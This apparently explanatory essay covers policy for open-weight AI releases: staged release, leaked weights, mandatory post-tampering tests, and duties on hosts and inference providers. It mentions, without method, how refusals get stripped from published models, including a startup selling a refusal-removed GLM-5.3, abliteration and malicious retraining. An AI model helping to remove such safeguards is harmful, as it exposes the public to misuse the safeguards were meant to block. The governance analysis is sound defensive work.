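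Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the company, report that selected security partners tested the model first. Z.ai then offered wider access through a hosted service and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. By September 2026, a startup was selling access to a version with its refusals removed. The early stages may have given defenders time to prepare, but they couldn't stop people from modifying the weights after publication.

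Staged release makes more sense if the developer is willing to stop at an intermediate stage. It could give approved auditors a copy of the base model, or offer researchers a hosted service, though a hosted service would rule out experiments that need weights or activations.

When a developer gives model weights only to approved users, a single leak can make them public. In 2023, Meta gave LLaMA 1 only to researchers who applied for it, and a copy was circulating online within about a week. A hosted service avoids that risk because users never receive the weights.

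Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which users run part of a model while the developer keeps the remaining layers on its servers. Generating each word then requires communication between the user and the developer's servers, which slows the model down. Attackers can reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and researchers do not yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold to prevent this.

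### Requiring tampering tests

If a rule required models to be tested after tampering, the tests would show what an attacker could do with a release. The rule would also cover base models without having to define them, because the testers would start with every file that the developer planned to publish.

Tse and colleagues recommend treating such tests as a necessary step before an open release. In their framework, a developer can publish the weights in full if the risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious retraining. The developer should restrict or stage the release if the risk is tolerable only with further measures, and suspend it if the model crosses a red line. They would also set the danger threshold lower for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't add protections after release.

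Cost is an obvious objection. OpenAI's test assumed an attacker with a budget of at least a million dollars, which a university or small company could not afford to imitate. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive tests only for releases that go beyond the best closed models, and simpler evaluations for those well below the frontier. This protects small developers, but someone must judge a model's capability correctly before the expensive tests begin.

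Passing a test is also weaker evidence than failing one. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly says it is unclear how to rigorously estimate worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

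Outside review would help, because a developer that designs, runs and judges its own test has a reason to stop testing once the result looks acceptable. METR's experience suggests that reviewers also need published thresholds and enough time for their recommendations to change the test.

The requirement would also need to attach consequences to alarming results. Zhang notes that official bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised restricting open releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to do so. Without one, a developer could report an alarming result and publish the weights anyway.

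### Duties on hosts and inference providers

Once a model is public, the companies that host its files have more control over its spread than its developer does. Bengio and colleagues consider removing a model from a large platform a significant barrier for many casual users, although determined people can still find copies elsewhere. Rules could also require hosts to check the identity of anyone who downloads a particularly dangerous model.

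Enforcing such duties would be difficult. Casper and colleagues report that platforms with many models struggle to identify the ones that break their rules. Tse and colleagues add that when someone uploads a modified model, the original restrictions on its use often do not carry over.

A ban on every model without refusals would also cover ordinary base models, many of which rarely refuse. A host would need to distinguish models that never had safeguards from those whose safeguards someone has removed. Refusal tests alone can't do this, but comparing a model's weights with those of the known base and tuned versions might.

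Inference providers, which run models for paying customers, are in a better position to prevent misuse of the largest models. Few people own the hardware needed to run a model with a trillion weights, so many would have to use a provider, which can apply the same external safeguards as the developer of a closed model. Requiring providers to apply these safeguards would not prevent misuse of a model with eight billion weights that people can run on their own gaming graphics cards.

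Responsibility is also unsettled when one person modifies an open-weight model and another uses it to cause harm. Tse and colleagues write that under the EU's rules, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Abliteration takes few resources and leaves most abilities unchanged, so it would probably trigger those duties only if regulators treated the loss of refusals as a significant change in systemic risk.
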